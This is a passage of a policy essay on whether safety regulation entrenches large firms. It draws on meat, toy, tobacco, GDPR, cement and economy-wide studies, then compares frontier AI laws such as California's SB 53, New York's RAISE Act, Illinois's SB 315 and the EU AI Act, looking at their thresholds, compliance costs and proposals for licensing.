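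It is hard to say how many toy makers the law drove out of the market, because American toy production had been moving to China for decades and a severe recession began just before the law passed. Mattel and Hasbro had led the industry since long before 2008. The law probably reduced the variety of toys on sale, given the stories of closures and withdrawals, but those stories don't show that it gave the two leaders a lasting gain in market share.

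Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011. The drop is encouraging, but the number of recalls also depends on how hard regulators look. Even without regulation, makers had reason to make safer toys after 2007, because that year's recalls were expensive and embarrassing.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, supported it alongside anti-smoking groups. That alliance closely matches Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The next-largest cigarette companies opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand.

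They had good reason to be suspicious, because limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win smokers away from the leader. The act also let tobacco products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without FDA authorization, while new products, including any that might be less harmful, had to wait for it.

Philip Morris did not gain much in cigarettes, however, and its share has since slipped to somewhat less than half of the market. The industry became more concentrated when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, but cigarette sales had been shrinking for decades, which gives companies a reason to merge with or without a new law.

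The approval rule mattered more for e-cigarettes, which the FDA brought under the act in 2016. By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied for authorization of millions of products, counting each flavour and strength separately. The agency rejected nearly all of them. The first e-cigarette it authorized, in October 2021, was Reynolds's Vuse. Reynolds had opposed the 2009 act, so a company's position on a law can be a poor guide to whether the law will help it.

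Newcomers could win authorization to sell e-cigarettes, but only with a great deal of money. NJOY, an independent company, won it in 2022, and Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, bought NJOY the next year for about $2.75 billion. Juul, which began as a start-up, received authorization in July 2025. By then, all the authorized e-cigarettes belonged to Juul or to companies owned by large tobacco firms.

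Disposable e-cigarettes from China, most of them unauthorized, took a large part of American sales, even though the authorization rule is, on paper, the clearest case of a rule concentrating a market. Weak enforcement kept the rule from entrenching the companies that had paid to obey it, because they had to compete with companies that ignored it.

The safety gain is uncertain. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but smoking had been falling since the 1960s, and taxes, indoor smoking bans and e-cigarettes probably contributed. The FDA's caution may have kept some teenagers from vaping and some smokers from switching to something less harmful.

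### Which kinds of rule favoured large firms?

Four famous industries are mainly useful for seeing which features of a safety rule concentrate a market. They can't show how often safety rules do this, because people tend to remember the scandals that make a good story.

Requiring approval before sale did the most damage to small firms, and the requirement was strictest for drugs and e-cigarettes. A company must pay for evidence and then wait for a decision before it earns anything, so it needs investors who can bear the delay and the risk of refusal. The meat inspectors of 1906 also had to approve meat before it was sold across state lines, but they worked at the plant and taxpayers paid them. A refusal to send an inspector could still shut out a small packer, so an approval system can exclude firms just by having too few staff.

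Rules that apply to each product separately favour companies that sell a few products in large numbers. They hurt craft toy makers and small e-cigarette companies with many flavours, and they led small meat plants to drop their specialties. Such rules could also put AI developers that release several models a year at a disadvantage, because testing every version costs far more than writing one safety protocol for the company.

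Relief for small firms was usually late or narrow. Small toy makers waited three years for it. Very small meat plants got two more years to prepare than large ones, which helped, but they still had to produce the same written plan. The 1906 exemption for local butchers was generous, and it left a good deal of filthy meat on sale.

Letting small firms share the fixed cost of compliance looks more promising than excusing them from the rule. Generic drug makers do this when they rely on the original company's trials. In 1908, Farrington proposed something similar for meat. Small butchers would use public slaughterhouses, which would have equipment none of them could afford alone and where one team of inspectors could examine every carcass. Germany already had more than 600 of these slaughterhouses.

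## What do statistical studies find about regulation and concentration?

Economists have also measured the effects of regulation by tracking thousands of businesses before and after a rule took effect. They have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) especially closely. The GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, with little relief for small firms. It covers almost any company that handles data about people in Europe, wherever the company is based, so researchers have struggled to find similar businesses to compare that it doesn't cover.

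### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to open the home pages of about 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, and recorded which vendors each page contacted each time.

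The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect and about 15% fewer a week later. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, then dropped one of the two, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal-sized firms scores 100.

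| Type of vendor | Index before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The overall rise in concentration disappeared in about six months. Among the four largest types of vendor, only advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained more concentrated in December.

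It isn't clear why the effect faded. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could bring small vendors back without being punished. If so, stricter enforcement would have made the concentration last longer. But websites had also been adding vendors for years before the law, and some of the rebound may be that trend resuming. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline and no unaffected group for comparison, so they trust their one-week estimates more than their six-month ones. The six-month estimates are more relevant here, though, because entrenchment means a lasting gain.

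Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied about 110,000 websites over a longer period, from a year before the law to six months after. They found that the index rose by only 1.7%, from 951 to 967.

The increases of 17% and 1.7% are closer than they look, because they amount to 25 and 16 points on the concentration index. Johnson and colleagues counted Google's advertising, analytics and other services as separate vendors, which gave them a low starting index. Peukert and colleagues combined these services, so Google's 29.7% share alone accounted for 881 of their 951 points. In their study, Google's share rose by 0.27 percentage points, which is enough to explain the whole increase in the index. Google lost about 2.6% of the websites it had served, but its competitors lost a larger share of theirs.

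Both studies suggest that regulation can favour large firms for reasons other than fixed compliance costs. Under the GDPR, a website can share legal responsibility for a vendor's violations, so a cautious website owner has a reason to choose a vendor with a good legal department, or at least a familiar name. A small vendor may lose customers this way even if it complies fully. However, the studies counted links between websites and vendors, so their results don't show how many small vendors closed or whether Google raised its prices.

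### Phone apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

The apps that left had only about 3% of total usage, so their departure hardly changed market concentration. The apps that were never launched could matter more. Apps launched after the law drew a 45% smaller share of usage than earlier ones had at the same age. If the law had discouraged only apps that nobody wanted, this share would have fallen much less than the number of launches did. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of launches also prevents about half of the future hits. The number of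 new apps reaching 100,000 installations, a stricter measure of success, fell by a slightly smaller 40%.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that many of the apps disappeared because Google removed them, rather than because of the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard. It then removed those whose developers hadn't updated them, in the largest purge in the store's ten years. The number of apps dropped by more than 116,000 in one day, weeks before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable fall.

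This is a convincing objection to the figure for apps leaving the store. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies, but only changes that came well before or well after the law. They also point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't. But Google was removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so its enforcement could have produced the same pattern.

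The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, because it also happened in Apple's store. It began before the law took effect, which could mean that developers were anticipating the law or that they were running out of new ideas. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. That is far less than half, although the survey missed developers who had left the business. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, but by less than 47%.

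The GDPR also had some of its intended effect. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the law to 44% afterwards, though part of that decline continued an earlier trend.

Investment data allow a better comparison. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* measures the investment gap between European industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't, then compares it with the same gap in the United States. This removes changes that affected all European start-ups or all data-heavy ones. After the GDPR, funding rounds in which American investors backed data-heavy European companies without a European partner fell by 19% relative to the comparison groups. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the work, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), reports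 that American investors made around 80 deals a month with European ventures in 2014 and about 50 after the law took effect. Less foreign money would make it harder for a European start-up to challenge an incumbent, though the 19% figure covers only one kind of funding.

### Cement plants

A rule that makes entry expensive enough can entrench incumbents without driving any of them out. The best evidence of this is in Ryan's *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), which studies American cement makers after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990.

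Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it far rarely pays, and a handful of plants supply each region. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing plants to obtain operating permits, which the industry estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million. Anyone building a new plant also had to pay engineers to study its likely effects on local air and water, which the industry estimated would cost another $5 million to $10 million.

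Ryan's method had three steps.

1. He used two decades of data to describe when companies built plants, expanded them or left the market, and how those decisions depended on the competition in their region.
2. He calculated what it must have cost to enter, expand or leave for those decisions to make sense, doing this separately for the periods before and after the amendments.
3. He simulated the industry with each set of costs and compared the results.

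After the amendments, entry became much more expensive, while other costs barely changed. Ryan estimated that the amendments cost cement buyers and producers a combined total of about $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion. Existing producers gained, however, because fewer new plants opened to compete with them. Counting only each plant's compliance costs would have wrongly suggested that these producers lost money.

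The estimate leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, so it doesn't show that the amendments were a mistake. It also depends on a model that would count anything else that made new plants less attractive after 1990 as a higher cost of entry. Ryan gives a good reason to suspect that the certification rules raised that cost, since regulators took 12 years to finalise emission limits for the newly covered pollutants and producers' running costs hardly changed in the meantime. The four largest companies' share of national sales rose from 28% in 1992 to 39% in 2002, but national shares are a poor measure of concentration in an industry with regional markets.

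### The whole economy

Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023) covers regulation in general rather than a single law. It uses machine learning to extract compliance costs from documents on every significant American regulation between 1970 and 2018. When an industry's regulatory costs rose, its small firms lost sales, workers and profits, while its large firms gained all three. Large firms also increased their markups, the gap between their prices and their costs. According to Marginal Revolution's *Attack monopoly power with deregulation* (2023), a blog post that draws on Singla's research, regulation explains 31% to 37% of the increase in market power since 1970. The post puts the average cost of regulation at $9,093 per employee at a typical small firm and $5,246 at a large one.

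That conflicts with Trebbi and Zhang's finding that mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden. In a working paper with Michael Simkovic, they identify compliance work from descriptions of each occupation's tasks and estimate that it cost firms an average of 1.3% to 3.3% of their wage bill from 2002 to 2014. The burden on mid-sized firms was 47% higher than on the smallest firms and 18% higher than on large ones, so the share of the wage bill spent on compliance must have been about 25% higher at large firms than at the smallest (1.47/1.18 ≈ 1.25). Singla's per-employee figures show the opposite gap.

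Counting outside lawyers' fees, which the wage bill leaves out, may not change this result much. The researchers' brief for the Cato Institute cites surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Those shares are too small to close the gap unless small firms rely on outside help far more than average, which they may well do.

The studies probably disagree partly because they use different data. Singla took costs from documents about regulations, while Trebbi and Zhang used data on companies' employees, which better reflects any exemptions or light enforcement for small firms.

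Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, found no sign that federal regulation had reduced business formation. Americans have been starting fewer businesses, relative to the number that exist, for decades. If regulation were the cause, the decline should have been steeper in industries where regulation grew faster, but it wasn't. However, Goldschlag and Tabarrok measured regulation from the text of the federal rulebook, which omits state and local rules. Text is also an imperfect measure of a rule's effect, because a long rule can cost little to follow and a short one, such as a ban on selling without approval, can close a market.

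Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result doesn't necessarily contradict Singla's. Rules could shift sales towards large firms without reducing the number of small firms that open each year. An average over thousands of rules can also hide a few very harmful ones, especially if many of the others exempt small firms. Thomas's finding that drug regulation damaged small companies' research could be correct even if most federal rules had no such effect.

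Regulation's effect on concentration can also last much longer in some industries than in others. A website can replace a vendor in an afternoon, so concentration among vendors could rise and fall within months. But a rule that discourages new cement plants can protect existing producers for decades, because companies build the plants to last that long.

### Which findings apply to AI?

The app study is most relevant to products built on AI models. Thousands of small companies make such products, often cheaply, and few can tell in advance which will succeed. If a rule on chatbots or personal data discouraged new AI products as the GDPR seems to have discouraged new apps, people would miss out on some products they would have liked. But the number of products could fall a lot without changing market shares much, because most small products have few users.

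The vendor studies apply to the choice of an AI model. If a law made hospitals partly responsible for errors by the models they use, they would have a reason to buy from a large developer that can sign a contract, produce test results and pay damages. Smaller developers would lose business even if the law placed no duties on them. A privacy rule could have the opposite effect, because a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to any developer.

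None of these studies covers a market much like the one for frontier models. Cement is the closest, since it has few producers and high entry costs. But the rules Ryan studied were toughest on new plants, and a cement company can use an old plant for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a test required for each new model would burden incumbents repeatedly. A rule requiring each developer to get approval only once would be more like the cement case. Ryan could also compare many regional markets, which nobody can do for frontier models.

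There is still little direct evidence on AI rules. The rate of AI start-up formation in the European Union fell relative to the United States after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. Fear of future costs may have contributed. But none of the Act's duties applied until February 2025, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off an investment boom centred on American companies. A better test would compare European start-ups whose products the Act regulates heavily with those it hardly affects, as the venture-capital researchers did with data-heavy industries. That test would measure the effect on AI products, but it wouldn't show whether the Act had kept anyone from training a frontier model.

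## Do frontier AI safety laws reach small developers?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws aimed at the most capable AI models. The American laws barely affect small developers, while the European law affects more of them. Each law applies above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. The American laws also set a revenue threshold, an annual income above which a company takes on more duties.

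### What each law requires

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and the other two states largely copied it. It covers any company that has used more than 10^26 FLOPs to train a general-purpose model, or has begun a training run meant to use that many. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), every such company must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who warn of a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

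A company that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also write a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, publish it, follow it and review it every year. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Only these large developers face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

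New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same thresholds. Developers there have 72 hours to report most incidents. Large developers must also register with the state's financial regulator and share the cost of running the programme. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its main addition is an outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the framework rules, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

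The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the basic duties (technical documentation and a copyright policy) begin at 10^23 FLOPs. At 10^25 FLOPs, a developer must also evaluate its model, reduce the risks it finds, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

Two American proposals would go further than California. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have a federal office license the auditors who inspect large developers (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). Anthropic's proposal from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also let the government block dangerous models.

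| Law or proposal | Compute threshold for fuller duties | Money threshold for fuller duties | Outside audit or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOPs | $500 million revenue | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions |
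| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Audit by a licensed body |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Required |

### How many companies do the laws catch?

Epoch AI's database had three models above 10^26 FLOPs in May 2026, according to CSIS. xAI made two of them, Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI made GPT-4.5. On that count, the fuller duties in California, New York and Illinois apply to two developers, and the federal draft would apply to the same two.

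The real number is probably higher, because Epoch AI can count only the models whose training computation it can estimate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also states that no model had reached 10^26 FLOPs, although Grok 3 had done so months earlier. Its estimate is best read as a count of companies with enough money and computing power to be covered.

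None of these companies is small. SB 53's lighter duties are for developers that pass the compute threshold but earn $500 million or less, and Epoch AI's list contains no such developer. This is because reaching the threshold is expensive. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 FLOPs would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A start-up can raise that much, and one that does can also afford to write a short report.

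The EU's fuller duties cover more developers. Epoch AI's database had about 15 further models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs, bringing the total to about 18, from at most 17 developers, since two of the models are Musk's. Hundreds of smaller models may fall under the basic duties, but nobody seems to have a reliable count.

Anthropic's proposal would start from the same 18 or so models but drop developers below both money thresholds. California's SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, along with that of its affiliates. If Meituan trained a model above 10^26 FLOPs, its food-delivery sales would make it a large developer under SB 53, but Anthropic's proposal wouldn't count those sales. A start-up with no sales that spent $1.5 billion of investors' money on AI research would have the lighter duties under SB 53 but the full duties under Anthropic's proposal. That start-up might well be the next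 challenger at the frontier, though the cost of an audit would be a small part of its budget.

### How SB 53 shrank

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have reached smaller companies, including some that spent as little as $10 million on computation to adapt an existing model. It would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training began, be able to shut their models down completely, and undergo yearly outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

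SB 53 started out narrower, and legislators cut it further to meet objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes:

- The revenue threshold for the fuller duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Outside audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill.

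A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a full safety framework under the earlier text but now needs only the short reports, which helps challengers. The largest companies also gained, because they no longer face an audit in California and their maximum fine is a tenth of what it was.

SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for what a safety framework must contain. A developer describes its own practices and then has to follow them, so it partly chooses its own compliance cost. A newcomer can promise less than Google does. John Bailey defends this approach in the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a careless developer can promise very little, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the law on these grounds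 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Both arguments seem right, because the flexibility that keeps compliance costs low for a new developer also limits how much safety SB 53 can guarantee.

### What does compliance cost?

No developer seems to have disclosed what it has spent complying with SB 53, and the law doesn't require it to. The closest official estimate is for a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have made developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter. The department expected between zero and 15 companies to report, and the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would average 333 hours each per year, as Rinehart calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025).

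The department didn't convert the hours into dollars. Rinehart quotes several hourly rates in discussing California's privacy rules, and these give a rough range.

| Who does the work | Hourly rate | Cost of 333 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | $42.67 | $14,200 |
| Mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers | $56.40 | $18,800 |
| Lawyer | $100.61 | $33,500 |
| Outside cybersecurity consultant | $148 | $49,300 |

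These figures are weak. If only five companies had to report and the total stayed at 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000 hours and its costs would triple. Several trade associations told the department that its total was too low. One chief executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year, but her business helps shops accept cryptocurrency, and she had no obvious way of knowing what AI developers would spend. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and got first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, which mainly shows how uncertain such estimates are.

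Rinehart suspects that officials tend to underestimate such costs. He cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 federal paperwork estimates, but the review found errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The Commerce rule also covered only reporting. A safety framework requires someone to test models, secure them and investigate incidents, which costs far more than reporting. The leading companies were already doing much of this work, so the law didn't create that cost for them. Anthropic said that SB 53's requirements largely matched its existing practices, according to Brookings. A newcomer without a safety team would have to build one. So the law may raise a challenger's costs more than an incumbent's, and Salop and Scheffman expect a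 dominant firm to gain when that happens.

Even so, the amounts look small next to the $500 million revenue threshold. The highest estimate, $815,500, is 0.16% of that. Compliance would have to cost $5 million a year to take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold.

Rules on products burden small companies more than frontier safety laws do. The official estimate for a risk assessment under California's privacy rules is 120 hours, or $6,768, in the first year. At a consultant's rate, it would be $17,760. Between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses might have to do one. Many are tiny compared with any frontier developer, and the requirement can apply to a business that has never trained a model.

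The biggest unknown is the price of the Illinois audit, which will depend on how many qualified auditors there are and how thoroughly they examine each company. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* warns that without an agreed way to evaluate AI companies, audits will be inconsistent and create uncertainty. That is a fair concern for newcomers, which have less experience satisfying auditors. But the law requires only one company-wide audit a year, so it avoids the per-product costs that hurt small toy makers and meat plants.

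A government could take over some of this cost by testing models itself, much as taxpayers paid for meat inspection after 1906. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, already evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements. So far its partners are the developers that need this help least: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research and safety testing, but only if the legislature funds it.

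### Would a company stay small to avoid the duties?

A threshold can discourage a firm from growing if crossing it suddenly raises the firm's costs. The best-known evidence is from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms just below that size. They estimated that the laws cost the firms above it as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. American companies behave similarly around thresholds for stock-market value, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*.

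Garicano and his colleagues found that small French firms gained from the laws overall, while workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms lost. Wages fell, so small firms got cheaper labour without having to follow the rules. These results only partly fit the argument that regulation entrenches large firms, since small firms gained, but a firm that stops growing at 49 employees will never challenge the leaders.

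The incentive to stop growing at $500 million in revenue looks much weaker. Suppose the fuller duties cost $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. Another $25 million in revenue would pay for the duties, so only a company that expected to stay between $500 million and $525 million would gain by staying at $500 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in less than four weeks.

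The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A company with billions in revenue could plan a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOPs and escape SB 53 entirely, giving up only a tenth of the computation. But a company that wanted to catch the leaders would eventually have to cross the threshold, since frontier models keep using more computation.

Phasing in the duties would make the step smaller. SB 53 does this somewhat by using the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that first passed $500 million in March 2027 wouldn't become a large developer until January 2028. Illinois's 90 days are less generous than the phase-in for meat plants, which gave the smallest plants two years longer than the largest to prepare written safety plans. A legislature could require the framework at once and the first audit two years later, with little loss of safety if incident reporting began immediately.

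Thresholds can also rise when they prove too low. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, first applied its stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. *Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026), a critique of such thresholds, notes that this threshold later rose to $100 billion and $250 billion.

### Will cheaper computing bring in small developers?

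A fixed compute threshold gets easier to reach as chips improve. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOPs by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. These are counts of models, so the number of developers will be lower. But as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues, a definition written for a handful of systems may end up covering a couple of hundred.

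SB 53's revenue threshold would spare small developers its fuller duties even as training gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, the $140 million training run from the earlier example will cost about $35 million in four years. A start-up that could afford it would fall under SB 53, but only under the lighter duties, because cheaper chips don't raise its revenue. The EU's rules have no revenue threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOPs costs about $14 million on the same assumptions and would cost $3.5 million in four years, so the EU's fuller duties could apply to companies that are clearly not giants.

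The EU offers other relief. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. Making that argument takes lawyers and test results, so raising the threshold for everyone would help small developers more. New York's regulator can also update its definitions, while California's technology department can only send the legislature recommended changes each year.

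Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That fits the purpose of the laws better, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, so companies the law was meant to exempt would have to pay for tests. By contrast, a developer knows before training how much computation it plans to use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that legislators be ready to change both the number and what it measures.

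Any exemption for small developers reduces safety. A company can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent only $6 million on its R1 model, although the work leading up to it cost far more. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The 1906 exemption created a similar problem in Indiana, where it kept uninspected slaughterhouses open and filthy. The EU addresses the risk from small models by letting its AI Office apply the fuller duties to individual models below 10^25 FLOPs. That seems better than lowering the threshold for everyone, provided the office uses the power sparingly.

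### Open-weight models

SB 1047's shutdown requirement alarmed developers of open-weight models because they can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. SB 53 dropped the requirement. Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights still counts as releasing the model, so a developer above the compute threshold must issue the usual report. But the framework's section on protecting weights from theft covers only unreleased weights, and companies can still release their models openly.

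Start-ups that adapt an open-weight model should not count as frontier developers under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOPs on a model. A start-up that downloads such a model and spends $50,000 retraining it has not used that much compute itself. The EU imposes some light transparency duties on companies that retrain models.

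Safety laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it may cover a Chinese developer whose weights New Yorkers download. But collecting a fine from a company with no American office would be difficult. Developers that obeyed the law would then have to compete with ones that ignored it, as makers of authorised e-cigarettes had to compete with sellers of unauthorised ones.

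### Who ends up paying?

Developers may try to pass their compliance costs on to the start-ups that rent their models, but for the largest developers these costs are small relative to revenue. If a safety programme costs $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could recover the money by raising prices 0.02%. A developer with $500 million in revenue would need a 2% rise, and its customers could switch to the larger rival. The smaller developer would probably have to absorb most of the cost, so compliance costs are a greater danger to a new frontier developer than to the start-ups that rent its models.

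Start-ups may also face demands that the law does not require them to meet. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors worry about indirect compliance costs for the companies they fund. Once the leading developers publish risk assessments, large customers and investors may expect them from every developer. Legislators can do little about this beyond offering a short standard form.

Lawmakers have more control over fees and fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million weighs more heavily on a smaller company. Anthropic's proposal would remove that difference by tying penalties to worldwide revenue. New York charges large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering its law. If the regulator divides the bill by revenue, the biggest companies will pay nearly all of it. Equal shares would be a heavier burden for the smaller developers that are charged.

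## Do licensing and agreed slowdowns protect the leaders?

Under the American state laws on frontier models, a developer publishes its reports and can then release its model without waiting for approval. Under a licensing regime, a developer may not train or release a model without official permission. The main burdens, as with new drugs, are delay and the risk of refusal.

Suppose a start-up spends $40 million a month on staff and computing and has nothing to sell until its first model is approved. Waiting 30 days for permission costs it $40 million, about 50 times the highest estimate of the cost of a year of reports under the Commerce Department's proposed rule. An established developer can keep selling its older models while it waits. It may lose more money in total, because a leading model earns the most before rivals match it, but it is much less likely to go bankrupt. An official who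 can refuse permission can also keep a newcomer out of the market altogether, however much money it has.

### The airline board and the safety agency

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler used as an example, decided which airlines could fly between American states. It confirmed the routes of the 16 airlines operating in 1938 and then refused nearly 100 petitions for new service before it began to loosen its rules in the mid-1970s. In 40 years the board approved no new trunk airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes, but it did license smaller airlines to serve local routes. Critics often leave out these smaller airlines and say that the board approved no new airline in that time.

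Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, argues that the Civil Aeronautics Board shielded both trunk and local airlines from new competitors and let them charge passengers fares as much as 50% to 100% higher than they could have without it. Congress had told the board to follow the "public convenience and necessity" but, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes, never defined the phrase, so the board could refuse almost any applicant.

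However, the board decided whether the country needed another airline, so it could turn down an applicant that was safe. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), handled safety. After Congress abolished the board's control over routes in 1978, new airlines entered even though the FAA's rules stayed in force, which shows that requiring permission on safety grounds doesn't have to close a market.

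Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is based on the FAA. An outside body would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. These criteria are much narrower than the "public convenience and necessity" standard, and a newcomer with a safe model should be able to meet them.

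The comparison is less reassuring if AI developers are more like aircraft makers than airlines, since an aircraft maker needs approval for each new design. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, probably mostly because designing one costs billions of dollars, but years of certification also make it harder for a third company to get started.

### How the government held back two models in 2026

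Congress has not passed an AI licensing law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order* reports that White House adviser David Sacks said companies could comply without delaying releases, while Dean Ball, a former adviser, said the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

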